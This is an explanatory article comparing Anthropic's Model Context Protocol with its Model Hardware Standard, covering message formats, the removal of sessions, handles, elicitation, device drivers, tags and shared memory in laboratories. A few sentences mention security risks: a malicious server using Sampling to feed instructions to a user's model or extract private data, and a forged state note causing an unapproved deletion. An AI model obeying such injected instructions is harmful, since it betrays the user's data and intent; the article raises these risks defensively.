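# The Model Hardware Standard and the Model Context Protocol: how Anthropic's two standards for connecting AI relate

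## What problem do the two standards address, and when did each appear?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) are two standards from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. MCP defines a common format for connecting AI systems to software and data, and MHS defines one for connecting them to physical equipment such as microscopes and robot arms. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. It opened MHS to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026 and plans to make it open source later.

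### Agents, harnesses, APIs and drivers

On its own, a language model can only take in text, and often images, and produce text. It can write a correct instruction for warming a sample to 37 degrees, but the heater won't respond unless something connects it to the model's output.

The software around the model, called its harness, supplies that link. The harness sends the model a task and a list of actions the model may request. The model's output names one of those actions, the harness passes the request to whatever can perform it, and the result comes back to the model as new text. The cycle then repeats. If the task is to keep a sample at 37 degrees, the model might first request a temperature reading. The result is 35.2, so the model requests more heat, and a minute later it requests another reading. An AI agent is a language model working this way, pursuing a task over many steps by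 calling tools (the actions on the list) and reading their results.

None of this works unless the program or device accepts commands from software. A person uses an email program through its windows and buttons, but other software uses it through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands such as "list the unread messages". Many devices have APIs too. A device also needs a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and the hardware, like the one people install for a printer.

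Connecting one harness to one API takes a piece of code, here called a connector, which is not hard to write. Anthropic noted in its August 2026 announcement of MHS that many developers already use Claude Code, its programming agent, to work with individual pieces of physical equipment. Connecting one agent to one device doesn't require a standard, but the difficulty grows with the number of things to connect.

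### Counting the connectors

If three AI applications each need a separate connector for each of six devices, developers have to write 3 × 6 = 18 connectors. If all nine parties adopt one shared format, each needs only one adapter to translate between its own way of working and that format, so the total falls to 3 + 6 = 9. In general, *m* applications and *n* devices need *m* × *n* connectors without a shared format and *m* + *n* adapters with one.

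Experiments often require devices to exchange data with one another too. For example, a camera may have to take its picture at the moment the microscope's stage stops moving. Linking six devices directly takes up to 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 more connections, one for each pair, though fewer in practice because some pairs have nothing to exchange. The nine adapters can also replace these links if the shared format covers traffic between devices as well as between devices and AI applications.

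| AI applications | Devices | Separate connectors | Adapters with a shared standard | Possible device-to-device links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 110 | 4,950 |

In the row with one application and six devices, a standard does not reduce the work on the AI side, because the laboratory needs seven adapters instead of six connectors. The laboratory can benefit only from the links between devices or from adapters that others have already written. The benefit from existing adapters could be large. According to Anthropic, Tecan is adding MHS support to its Fluent liquid handlers (robots that pipette). Once Tecan has done so, laboratories that own a Fluent will not need to do that work themselves.

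With a standard, a seventh device added to the example needs one adapter instead of three connectors and up to six links to the other devices.

Alek Kemeny, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described MCP as "kind of like the USB for AI to software connection" to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*. Computers once had different sockets for keyboards and printers, and USB replaced most of them with a single kind. The comparison holds for the number of separate connections that have to be built, because a manufacturer builds to the standard once, without knowing which products its own will connect to.

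However, counting connectors treats each one as the same amount of work, and AI models now write much of this code. When Anthropic released MCP, it advertised that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its model at the time, was good at building the adapters. If a model can produce a connector in minutes, eighteen of them are less of a burden than they were. But somebody must still test each one and repair it when a vendor changes an API, and a mistake in code that moves a robot arm can break equipment.

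### The problem in software

A company may keep its documents in Google Drive, its conversations in Slack and its code on GitHub. Each service has an API with its own command names, authentication method and response format, so a connector that fetches documents from Google Drive cannot fetch conversations from Slack.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) said that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation," and that even the most capable models were isolated from the data that would have made their answers useful. Anthropic proposed one protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) to replace the separate connectors, and published ready-made adapters for six popular systems, including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Such an adapter is called an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications in the format that MCP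 defines.

These services have APIs, and most are only software. Laboratories are harder to connect because they include physical equipment, which may lack an API.

### The problem in the laboratory

Measuring the amount of protein in a sample takes several machines, which must handle the sample in a particular order. Automating this sequence requires custom code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026), that code is slow to write because researchers have to learn each machine's API separately, and the APIs are often incompatible. One machine may support only Python while another uses Java.

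Even a camera and a microscope stage needed a custom integration before they could work together, according to Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). "Every device you add complicates the picture," Bast said, as quoted by Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. Integrating the devices for a complicated experiment took weeks. Anthropic says this work generally takes weeks, if not months, in laboratories and factories, and claims that MHS cuts it to hours or minutes.

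Vendors have already solved parts of this problem. MBF Bioscience makes ScanImage, a program that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories and can control lasers, focusing devices and stages from many manufacturers. But an experiment in two-photon microscopy, which uses a laser to image living tissue, often involves other equipment, such as hardware that gives an animal stimuli and rewards and video cameras that record its behaviour. All of this equipment has to be synchronised with the images. According to MBF Bioscience, scientists frequently write the scripts that connect these parts themselves and tailor them to one experiment or laboratory.

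The neuroscientist Virginie Ruetten's experimental rig at Janelia ran on seven programs from different vendors, with no shared interface. *Model Hardware Standard*, the technology company noze's digest of accounts by Anthropic's partners, reports that the programs had to start in a fixed order and that adding a camera used to take several days.

In a set-up at Carnegie Mellon University, which noze also describes, three machines each accepted commands differently. A scheduling program watched a folder for job files and sent commands to a robot arm. The liquid handler accepted only a Windows-specific form of scripting. The plate reader, which measures samples in a tray of small wells, had no programming interface, so a person had to click in a window on a screen. The equipment was spread over three computers.

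That plate reader shows a limit of MHS. Anthropic acknowledges that the standard does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, and the company is working with manufacturers to build one in. According to noze, however, the Carnegie Mellon team wrote drivers for its instruments, presumably by having software operate the on-screen window in place of a person.

An agent can have full access to a robot arm's commands but no record of the arm's weight, which matters for moving it safely and may not be in the code. Facts like this have mostly been kept in paper manuals, on somebody's computer or in the memory of the person who runs the machine. Anthropic argues that incompatible interfaces were therefore only part of the problem, because even connected devices had no common way to share data with an agent, and the agent had no common way to operate them safely.

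Anthropic overstates the gap when it says in its announcement that "so far there has been no standardized way" to integrate laboratory devices. Standards for laboratory instruments already exist, and the best established open one, SiLA 2, dates from 2018. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol for connecting agents to instruments, argues more narrowly that the older standards assume the instrument will be controlled by a conventional program that knows in advance exactly which commands to issue. An agent often works out which commands to issue as it goes. This mismatch better describes the gap that MHS is meant to fill.

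### When each standard appeared

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard on 25 November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created it. The payments company Block was among the first companies to build it into their systems, and several makers of programming tools, such as Replit and Sourcegraph, were working on support at launch.

Anthropic's competitors followed within about a year. By 9 December 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted MCP, and more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Without a shared standard, connecting those three products to 10,000 servers would have required 30,000 separate connectors. Nobody would have written most of them, so the more realistic result may be that most of those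 connections would not exist. On 9 December, Anthropic also transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source projects.

The beginning of MHS is harder to date. Anthropic describes it as a collaboration with Janelia, HHMI's biomedical research centre in Virginia, but gave no starting date when it announced the standard. According to noze, MHS grew from Bast's idea of a shared dictionary, a table of named values in a computer's memory that any program controlling the equipment can read. Anthropic's wider partnership with HHMI became public on 2 February 2026, when Fortune published *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. The Decoder's *Anthropic partners with leading research institutes to tackle biology's data bottleneck* reported that, under the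 partnership, HHMI would develop agents at Janelia that connect experimental knowledge to scientific instruments. This sounds much like MHS, so the standard may have grown out of the partnership. But work on it may equally have begun earlier, since Kemeny said in August 2026 that Anthropic had spent the past year putting AI to work in laboratories and factories, and kept running into the lack of a common way to connect a model to equipment.

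On 27 August 2026, twenty-one months after the release of MCP, Anthropic announced MHS as a research preview, giving selected partners early access before a general release. Kemeny, an Anthropic employee, predicted that "What MCP did for software, MHS will do for the hardware world," as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. MHS had only a small number of users at the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of AI agents, more cautiously treats MHS as a proposed interface, comparable to earlier software interfaces rather than to a general-purpose robot brain. The paper argues that a common driver can reduce integration work but cannot make a model understand how fluids behave or when two arms will collide.

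MCP connects AI applications to software tools and data sources. MHS connects AI agents to physical devices that software can operate, and connects those devices to one another.

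## How does MCP connect a model to software?

MCP defines the messages that pass between an AI application and an MCP server. Each message is a short piece of text in JSON, a widely used format for structured data. A request consists mainly of an identifying number, the name of a method and the inputs for that method.

### Host, client and server

MCP's documentation calls the AI application the host. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. The host creates a separate MCP client for each MCP server the user connects, and that client sends requests to the server and receives its replies. In an example from MCP's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code creates one client for Sentry, a service that records software errors, and another for a server for local files. The language model doesn't connect to either server itself. The host, which acts as the model's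 harness, connects to them through its clients.

The server for local files runs on the user's computer, while the Sentry server runs on Sentry's machines. A host exchanges messages with a local server through the operating system's standard input and output, and with a remote server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The messages have the same format either way. A local server usually has one client, but a remote server may have many.

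A server receives only what a request contains. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to look into another. Suppose an airline's confirmation is in the user's email and the flight has to go into the calendar. The host fetches the email through one client, the model reads the dates in it, and the host sends a second request to the calendar server through another client. This way the company that runs the calendar never receives the email. The drawback is that even a simple transfer between two services goes through the host, and usually through the model.

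### Tools, resources and prompts

A server can offer three kinds of thing, and the Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* assigns control of each to a different party.

| Offered by the server | Example | Who decides when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: an action | Create a calendar event | The model |
| Resource: read-only data | The calendar entries for June 2027 | The application |
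| Prompt: a ready-made instruction | "Plan a vacation", with blanks for the destination and budget | The user |

The model requests a tool when the task seems to need it. A resource has an address, such as `calendar://events/2027-06`, and the application decides whether to load it, how much of it to give the model, and whether to let the user select it. The user chooses when to start a prompt, often by typing a slash and the prompt's name. Using one of these features can lead to using another. For example, a vacation prompt from a travel server can cause the model to call a forecast tool on a weather server.

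This division of control is a convention. MCP does not prescribe an application's interface, so a host can hide a tool from the model or hold a call until the user approves it. Server authors can also choose how to classify some of what they offer. For example, an author could offer the June calendar entries as a resource or write a tool that looks them up. The tool would let the model fetch the entries when it needs them, instead of depending on the application to have loaded them.

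### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected a calendar server to Claude Desktop and asks Claude to book a dentist appointment for 3 pm on 18 June 2027. The messages below leave out some required fields, and the tool is a simplified version of one in MCP's documentation.

The client sends a request with the method `tools/list`, and the server replies with the tools it offers:

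```json
{
  "tools": [{
    "name": "createCalendarEvent",
    "description": "Adds one event to the user's calendar. Use local time.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "title": "text, required",
      "start": "date and time, required",
      "end": "date and time, required"
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000
}
```

The `description` is written in ordinary language for the model. The `inputSchema` lists the permitted inputs, and real servers write it in a stricter notation called JSON Schema. The last field sets how long the client may reuse the list, in milliseconds. The value here is equal to five minutes.

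The host combines the lists from all connected servers and gives them to the model along with the user's request. The model selects `createCalendarEvent` and fills in the inputs. It cannot see the server's code, so it has only the name, the description and the schema to go on. The host reads the model's choice, finds the client for the calendar server, and may ask the user for approval. The client then sends the call:

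```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "createCalendarEvent",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Dentist",
      "start": "2027-06-18 15:00",
      "end": "2027-06-18 15:30"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the inputs and runs its own code, which might in turn call the API of Google Calendar. When the code finishes, the server returns a result:

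```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Added 'Dentist' on 18 June 2027, 15:00 to 15:30."
  }],
  "isError": false
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation. The model can then tell the user about the appointment or request another tool. A result can also contain images, audio, links, or structured data for other programs to process.

A server reports failures in two ways, because a model can correct some mistakes but not others. If a client requests a tool that does not exist, the server returns a numbered error, which the host may pass to the model. If the model supplies invalid input, such as a date in the past, the server returns a normal result with `isError` set to true and a written explanation. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass this explanation to the model, which can then try again with a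 different date.

### Why the July 2026 revision removed sessions

MCP identifies its versions by date. In May 2026, the MCP project described the upcoming version, 2026-07-28, as the largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision's main purpose was to make remote servers easier to run.

In the November 2025 version of MCP, a client had to send an `initialize` message before it could call a tool. The message gave the client's MCP version and the optional features it supported, and the server replied with its own. A remote server could also issue a session ID, which the client then had to include in every later request.

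This handshake caused trouble for busy servers. A company with heavy traffic runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among them. Only the copy that carried out the handshake had the session data. Operators therefore had to send each client to the same copy every time or keep the session data in storage that all copies shared. When a copy failed, its clients had to start again. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) gives these problems as reasons for removing the handshake.

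Sessions also had no agreed length. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one session from launch until the user closed them, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A shopping server might store the user's basket in the session. The basket would then be gone by ChatGPT's next call, while in most desktop applications two separate conversations would share it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, has described a worse case, in which instructions from one conversation influence another.

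The final version, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July, has neither the handshake nor the sessions. Every request carries the client's MCP version and capabilities in the `_meta` field, as in the calendar call above, so any copy of a server can answer it. If the server does not support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it supports, and the client tries again with one of them. A client can optionally send a `server/discover` request to learn a server's features in advance.

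Requests are slightly longer as a result, but clients can send fewer of them. Under the old rules, a tool list from one session might not be valid in the next, so clients had to fetch it again. If an agent started 20 subagents (agents that each handle part of a task) and each used 10 servers, they would need 200 list requests before doing any work. Under the new rules, the first agent can fetch 10 lists and share them with the subagents.

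These gains required developers to rewrite code. The project's main development kits, which programmers use to build clients and servers, have close to half a billion downloads a month, and any server that relied on session numbers needed changes. MCP also no longer permits some designs. For example, a database server could previously hide its query tool until the model had called a tool to connect. Now one call must not change the list of tools that a later request returns, although the list can still differ between users with different permissions.

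### Remembering something between calls

A server can still store information between calls, but it has to give the stored item an explicit name, called a handle. In Alexander's example, the model calls a tool named `create_basket`, which returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`. When the model later calls `add_item`, it passes that handle as an input, and the server uses it to look up the basket. The client only transmits the handle. MCP has no special field for handles, so the protocol treats them as ordinary text.

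Handles let agents share some resources and keep others separate, which sessions did not allow. Suppose three subagents are shopping for one order. They need to share a basket, but each needs its own web browser, or they will keep navigating away from one another's pages. With sessions, they would have to share both the basket and the browser, or neither. With handles, the main agent creates one basket and passes its handle to all three, and each subagent opens its own browser.

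In some cases the server did not need to remember anything. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a server with one tool for selecting an environment, such as the live system or a test copy, and another for reading the latest log entries. The server has to remember the selection to return the right logs. If the log tool takes the environment as an input instead, the request itself specifies which logs to return.

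One objection to handles is that the model now has to carry them, and it might copy one incorrectly or lose it when the host shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory. Alexander replies that models already copy file paths and web addresses reliably, and that a model that had lost the relevant results would also forget what was in a session's basket. The second reply is only partly convincing, because if the session were still open, the model's next call would reach the same basket anyway. A model that loses a handle can't reach the basket unless the server has a tool for listing the user's baskets, which Alexander recommends but MCP does not require. But a handle stays in the saved conversation, so a user who reopens the chat on another device can continue with the same basket, which few applications managed to support with sessions.

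### Asking the user a question in the middle of a call

If the user already has a meeting at 3 pm on 18 June, the calendar server could refuse to book the dentist's appointment, but it would be more useful to ask the user whether to book it anyway. In MCP, a server's request for user input is called "elicitation".

Before July 2026, the server sent its question as a new request while the original call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains. Without sessions, a server needs some other way to connect the answer to the call. In the new method, Multi Round-Trip Requests, the server ends the first exchange by returning its question as a result:

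```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "overlap": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "message": "You have a meeting at 15:00. Book anyway?"
    }
  },
  "requestState": "k7Qz..."
}
```

The host shows the question to the user. The client then sends the whole `createCalendarEvent` call again under a new number, adding the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. The server can use `requestState` to record how far it had got. Since the second call contains everything needed, a different copy of the server can complete it.

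The note passes through the client, where someone could alter it. For example, if a server uses the note to record that the user approved a deletion, a forged note could cause a deletion that nobody approved. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to protect the note against tampering, for instance with a cryptographic code, whenever a change could do more than make the request fail. A server may ask a client a question only if the client has declared support for it, and the server might not get an answer.

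Supabase, a database hosting company, had designed its MCP server to work without sessions even before the revision, so the server could not easily request input from users. Inian Parameshwaran, Supabase's head of product, said the new method lets users confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before the company's tools proceed.

### Long jobs

Some calls take too long for a client to keep a connection open until the answer arrives. If the calendar tool has to find a date that forty people confirm, the answer may take days, but many clients and networks close a connection after a few seconds.

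The Tasks extension, an optional addition to MCP that Amazon Web Services contributed to, handles these cases. The server returns a task number and a suggested interval for checking back instead of a result. The client sends `tasks/get` requests at that interval and receives the current status, which is `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. If the server needs an answer from the user, the client sends it with `tasks/update`. Once the job is complete, the reply contains the result that the original call would have returned. The task number remains valid if the client crashes or loses its connection, so the client can resume checking later.

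A client can ask the server to cancel a job at any time. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server only has to acknowledge the request, and the job may still run to completion. A user who cancels a large calendar import could still find all of the entries in the calendar.

Tasks appeared in November 2025 as an experimental part of MCP itself. The July revision moved them into an extension and changed how they work, so early adopters had to adapt their code. Both client and server must support the extension. Without it, a client that loses its connection during a call has to send the call again as a new request, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. If the server had already added the dentist's appointment before the connection broke, the repeated call could add it again, unless the server prevents duplicates.

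### Roots, Sampling and Logging

The revision also deprecated three features, meaning they still work but developers should stop building on them. Roots lets a client specify which folders a server should work in. Sampling lets a server obtain text from the language model in the user's application. Logging lets a server send records of its activity to the client.

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) argued that the benefits of these three features did not justify the work of supporting them. Few clients had implemented Roots or Sampling, and servers could ignore Roots. Established logging tools already served the purpose of Logging. Sampling was also a security risk, because a malicious server could use it to feed instructions to the user's model or extract private data.

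Instead of using Sampling, a server developer who needs a language model should now connect directly to a model provider. The developer then has to choose a provider and pay for its model, whereas Sampling uses whichever model the user already has. Developers have time to make the change, since the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* rules out removing Sampling before the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

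### What the server's author decides

MCP specifies how a client calls a tool such as `createCalendarEvent`, but not what the server does when the call arrives. The server's developer could write code that only adds the event, that also emails everyone invited, or that first deletes the day's other appointments. All three versions could exchange the same messages with the client. The specification requires servers to check their inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call a tool, but a client cannot verify through MCP that the developer has implemented any of this.

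The description is also the author's responsibility. MCP does not require one or check it against the code. A schema can guarantee that `start` contains a date and time, but not that the model and the server use the same time zone. If the server expects London time and the description doesn't say so, a model working for a user in New York can send a valid call that puts the dentist appointment at the wrong time, and the server would still report success. An author can also define the format of a tool's results, which the server must then follow, but a correctly formatted result can still be false. MCP also has optional labels for a tool's behaviour, which clients must not trust unless they trust the server.

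An honest author can also leave out information the model needs. Alexander advises authors to state in the `create_basket` description how long a basket lasts, because the model isn't given rules that appear only in the server's manual.

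## How does MHS connect an agent to a physical device?

Missing information matters more with physical equipment than with software, because a wrong command can ruin a sample or bend a needle. The MHS driver therefore stores facts that a person would otherwise look up or ask a colleague about, in addition to passing commands to the device.

Anthropic has not yet published the MHS specification. noze found no official repository when it looked on 29 August 2026, and no public text had appeared by early December. Anthropic and the companies in the preview have described what each part of MHS does, but not the exact form of a command.

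### The driver and its two commands

One manufacturer's heater may take a short text command over a USB cable, while another's takes a call to a Python library. An MHS driver accepts the same basic commands for both and translates them into the form each heater requires. MHS needs a device with a programmable interface because a driver can't send commands to a heater whose only control is a dial.

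Anthropic calls the basic commands primitives and gives two examples: a read, such as "get temperature", and a write, such as "set temperature". *Robots working together*, a Strands Agents post about the robotics library through which Amazon Web Services will support MHS, lists exactly these two.

Reading and writing values works well for a temperature, but Anthropic has not explained how MHS represents actions, such as picking up a pipette tip or starting a recording. MHS may treat an action as a setting, as industrial controllers often do. The controlling program would write "on" to a value called "recording", and the machine would start to record. Factories have worked this way for decades with Modbus, a protocol in which a controller reads and writes numbered registers in a machine.

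MBF Bioscience is testing a single driver for its microscope program, ScanImage, that covers both the setup and the running of an imaging session. Before the session, an AI agent or an ordinary program can set the area to scan, the timing and the detector channels. During the session, the agent or program can fetch images as they arrive, each with a record of its region, channel and time. It can also change a few settings without interrupting the scan, and monitor the instrument's progress and health closely enough to tell a slow run from a failing one.

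All the equipment that ScanImage controls could therefore look to an agent like one device with one driver. MBF Bioscience was still testing the driver when it announced it, and had not released it to customers.

### Finding devices on a network

Before an agent can read a heater's temperature, it has to find the heater and connect to it. With MCP, the user normally connects each server to the application. MHS drivers present devices in a standard format so that agents and devices can find one another across a network.

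Strands Robots, for example, has its own discovery system. Once a developer turns on networking for a robot, the robot broadcasts its presence at regular intervals and shares its state and camera images. An agent that joins later can see which robots are present and what they are doing, without anyone having to maintain a central list.

These messages can travel over Zenoh, a protocol for direct connections on a local network, or through Amazon's cloud. In the pre-release version, MHS is a third option. According to Strands Agents, a developer can switch to it by changing one setting, without changing the agent's code. A simulated robot can also join an MHS network, so a laboratory could try an agent's plan on a simulated arm before moving the real one. These details don't show how MHS itself performs discovery, since Strands Robots may hide the differences between the three options.

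With discovery, an instruction doesn't have to name a particular machine. At Tetsuwan Scientific, one of the preview partners, a protocol can specify five minutes of spinning at 15,000 revolutions per minute. According to noze, the company's software searches the network for a suitable centrifuge and converts the speed into that machine's settings.

### Why the driver contains notes in ordinary language

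A robot arm's weight may be missing from its code, but it affects how fast the arm can safely move. At the same speed, an arm with twice the moving mass hits things with twice the energy and is harder to stop. An agent that knows the weight can choose a lower speed near glassware.

Tags are notes in ordinary language inside the driver, and Anthropic explains them using the arm's weight. Manufacturers can also contribute such information. The Next Web reports an example in which a vendor specifies how fast and through which angles an AI may move a heavy arm. The vendor knows the arm's weight but not details that only the laboratory knows, such as a shelf somebody has put above it.

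Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. An interview could help experienced users describe things they know but wouldn't think to write down. For a heater, the agent might ask where the temperature sensor sits, how long the heater takes to warm up, and whether anything goes wrong when the lid is open. But the agent often can't check the answers. If the user gives an arm's weight in pounds and the tag records the number as kilograms, every agent that later uses the arm will start with the wrong weight.

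The driver automatically produces a reference file from the tags, listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The driver cannot enforce a limit that is only described in words, so each enforced limit must also exist in a form that the driver can check against a command.

This file may not tell the agent all it needs, although Anthropic says it gives the agent "everything it needs to know to operate the device." In a test at the biotechnology company Genentech, according to Anthropic, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that foam in protein samples was causing errors, which Claude had treated as software bugs. A description of a pipetting robot would not necessarily mention foam, because foam depends on the liquid. Somebody could add a tag about foam, but probably only after seeing the problem.

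### A heater from start to finish

The following example uses the parts that Anthropic describes, but the heater, the numbers and the order of steps are invented. A researcher asks an agent to warm some samples to 37 degrees and keep them there for ten minutes.

1. The agent searches the network and finds a heating block that holds small tubes.
2. The agent opens the block's reference file. The block measures its current temperature and has one adjustable setting, the target temperature. The driver rejects targets above 60 degrees. A technician's tag adds that the sensor is in the metal, and that the liquid in the tubes takes about two minutes longer to warm up.
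3. The agent reads the current temperature, which is 21.4 degrees.
4. The agent writes 37 as the target. The driver checks this number against the limit, translates the command and sends it to the heater.
5. The agent reads the target back and gets 37, so the heater has accepted the setting. The block itself is still at 22 degrees.
6. The agent reads the current temperature every thirty seconds until it reaches 37.
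7. The agent waits two more minutes because of the tag, and then starts the ten-minute count.

The target and the current temperature are separate values, and a successful write changes only the target. If the heating element had burned out, the write would still set the target to 37, but the block would stay at 22. The agent could discover this only by reading the current temperature again.

Without the tag, the agent would have started counting two minutes early. Every command would have succeeded, and the samples would have spent about eight minutes at 37 degrees instead of ten.

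### Three ways to send a command

Anthropic lists three ways for an agent to control MHS devices: MCP, the command line and code files. Through MCP, an application such as Claude Desktop could offer a device's commands to the model as tools, alongside the user's calendar and email. On the command line, an agent types commands into a terminal. Programming agents such as Claude Code already work this way, and a technician could type the same commands to check what an agent did.

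A code file is a script that chains driver commands from one or more devices. Anthropic recommends scripts for long tasks and for work that has to run faster than the agent can reason. Suppose a microscope must photograph 1,000 positions, and the agent takes three seconds to read each result and request the next movement. Those pauses would add 50 minutes. A script can move the stage as soon as each picture is finished, and the agent can start the whole sequence with a single line of code.

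Models may not always be this slow. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a common view among researchers that language models could help with high-level planning but responded too slowly to fully control a robot. Critics also doubted their spatial and physical understanding. Isola thinks these limitations are starting to disappear. Faster models would reduce the need for scripts, but a laboratory that repeats a procedure every day would still have reason to use one, because a script costs almost nothing to run and a person can inspect it beforehand.

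### How Claude turned an experiment into a script

Anthropic observed this change from reasoning to a script when Claude used MHS to align a laser. Claude repeatedly made an adjustment and used a camera to see how the beam had moved. Once it had learned how the adjustments affected the beam, it wrote a deterministic script, which always responds to the same readings with the same commands. The script could then align the laser as a single command, without any reasoning by Claude.

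A simple version of such a script needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose two motorised screws tilt a mirror, and the camera shows the laser beam as a bright spot. By trying each screw, the agent finds that one step of screw A moves the spot 4 pixels to the right and 1 pixel up. One step of screw B moves it 3 pixels up. The next morning, the spot is 20 pixels to the left of its target and 11 pixels below it. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of steps for the two screws, the script has to solve:

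- 4*a* = 20 for the horizontal distance
- *a* + 3*b* = 11 for the vertical distance

The answer is five steps of screw A and two of screw B. Without the script, an agent would have to experiment with the screws again or at least work out the answer from its earlier notes.

The script depends on the setup staying as it was when the agent explored. If somebody turns the camera upside down while cleaning it, the same calculation will move the beam away from the target. A safer script would take another picture after each movement and stop if the spot had not moved closer to the target. The agent could then explore again and update the numbers in the script.

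noze argues that all the published pilots follow this pattern, in which the agent produces a script and then leaves. It considers this the most solid part of MHS, because people can read a script and keep a record of its versions. The laser example fits, but the pattern is not universal. At the University of Washington, an agent supervises a DNA-copying procedure while it runs and stops it at the right moment. Anthropic also expects agents to stay involved in some experiments, where they would monitor results and change settings as conditions change.

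### The shared dictionary at Janelia

Two devices that only need to exchange a value often don't need an agent. Arco Bast's shared dictionary at Janelia, from which MHS grew, lets them do this directly. Each entry pairs a name with a current value, such as "stage position" with "12.5 millimetres". The dictionary is in shared memory, an area of memory that several programs can use at the same time.

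For example, the program that controls a microscope's stage could keep an entry that records whether the stage is moving. The camera's program could watch that entry and take a picture when it changes to "stopped". Neither program would need code written for the other. With MCP, the value would have to pass through the host.

Shared memory is also fast. A program can typically read a value from it in less than a millionth of a second, while a model may take seconds to respond. Bast told Buntz that MHS devices "communicate at bare-metal speed", meaning roughly as fast as the hardware allows. He also said that the agent has access to the same context. Bast has used MHS to control a microscope that examines neurons, moving it across a sample, changing its depth and capturing side views in real time.

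Virginie Ruetten, who studies sleep, used MHS on the two-photon microscopy rig that had needed seven vendor programs. The detectors ran in the programming environment MATLAB, and the cameras ran in other software. According to noze's summary of Ruetten's account, a single dictionary in shared memory replaced the seven programs. Anthropic says only that Ruetten used MHS to unify the rig, so some of the vendors' software may still be running underneath.

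Adding a camera to the rig used to take days and now takes minutes. According to noze, Ruetten says this is because a new camera needs to connect only to the dictionary, so integration no longer gets harder as the number of devices grows. This makes the saving plausible, but the evidence is one scientist's experience with one rig. It is also unclear whether the few minutes include writing a driver for the camera. If they do not, a laboratory with an unusual camera could take longer to add it the first time.

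Ordinary shared memory works only between programs on the same computer. The equipment at Carnegie Mellon was spread over three computers, so MHS must also be able to send values over a network, where messages take longer and can get lost. A second problem is that two programs might write different target positions for the same stage at almost the same moment. Programmers often solve this with a lock, which lets only one program write at a time. Anthropic has not explained how MHS handles either problem.

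### What outside developers still cannot check

Anthropic has not published MHS's message formats, so a developer outside the preview cannot be sure that a driver they write will work with other MHS software. Companies such as MBF Bioscience must have access to enough unpublished information to build their own drivers.

Anthropic has also published no timing guarantees. "Bare-metal speed" describes how fast devices normally communicate, but some experiments need a guaranteed maximum delay. If a camera has to take its picture within one millisecond of a laser pulse, a single delay of five milliseconds would spoil the picture, even if the average delay were a tenth of a millisecond.

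MHS also has no public conformance tests to check whether a driver follows the standard. Two heater drivers could both be labelled as supporting MHS but report success at different times, one when the heater accepts a new target and the other when it reaches that temperature. An agent that expected the second driver's behaviour but was using the first would start its experiment with cold samples.

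noze also found no written security model. Some developers have started without the specification, and noze found several projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that responded to Anthropic's announcement. One of them openly describes itself as a stopgap until the real specification arrives.

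## Is MHS built on MCP, and what carries over?

Published accounts disagree about how MHS relates to MCP. In Fortune, Forlini wrote that MHS is "built on" MCP, which would mean that a laboratory cannot use MHS without MCP. Anthropic wrote that any harness can reach MHS "using standard protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol." It listed MCP, the command line and code files as ways to control devices, so by its description a laboratory can use MHS without MCP.

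### What "built on" would mean

Web pages are built on the internet's basic protocols, so a browser must use those protocols to load a page. If MHS were built on MCP in the same way, every MHS command would travel as an MCP message, and even a short script that reads a thermometer would need an MCP client.

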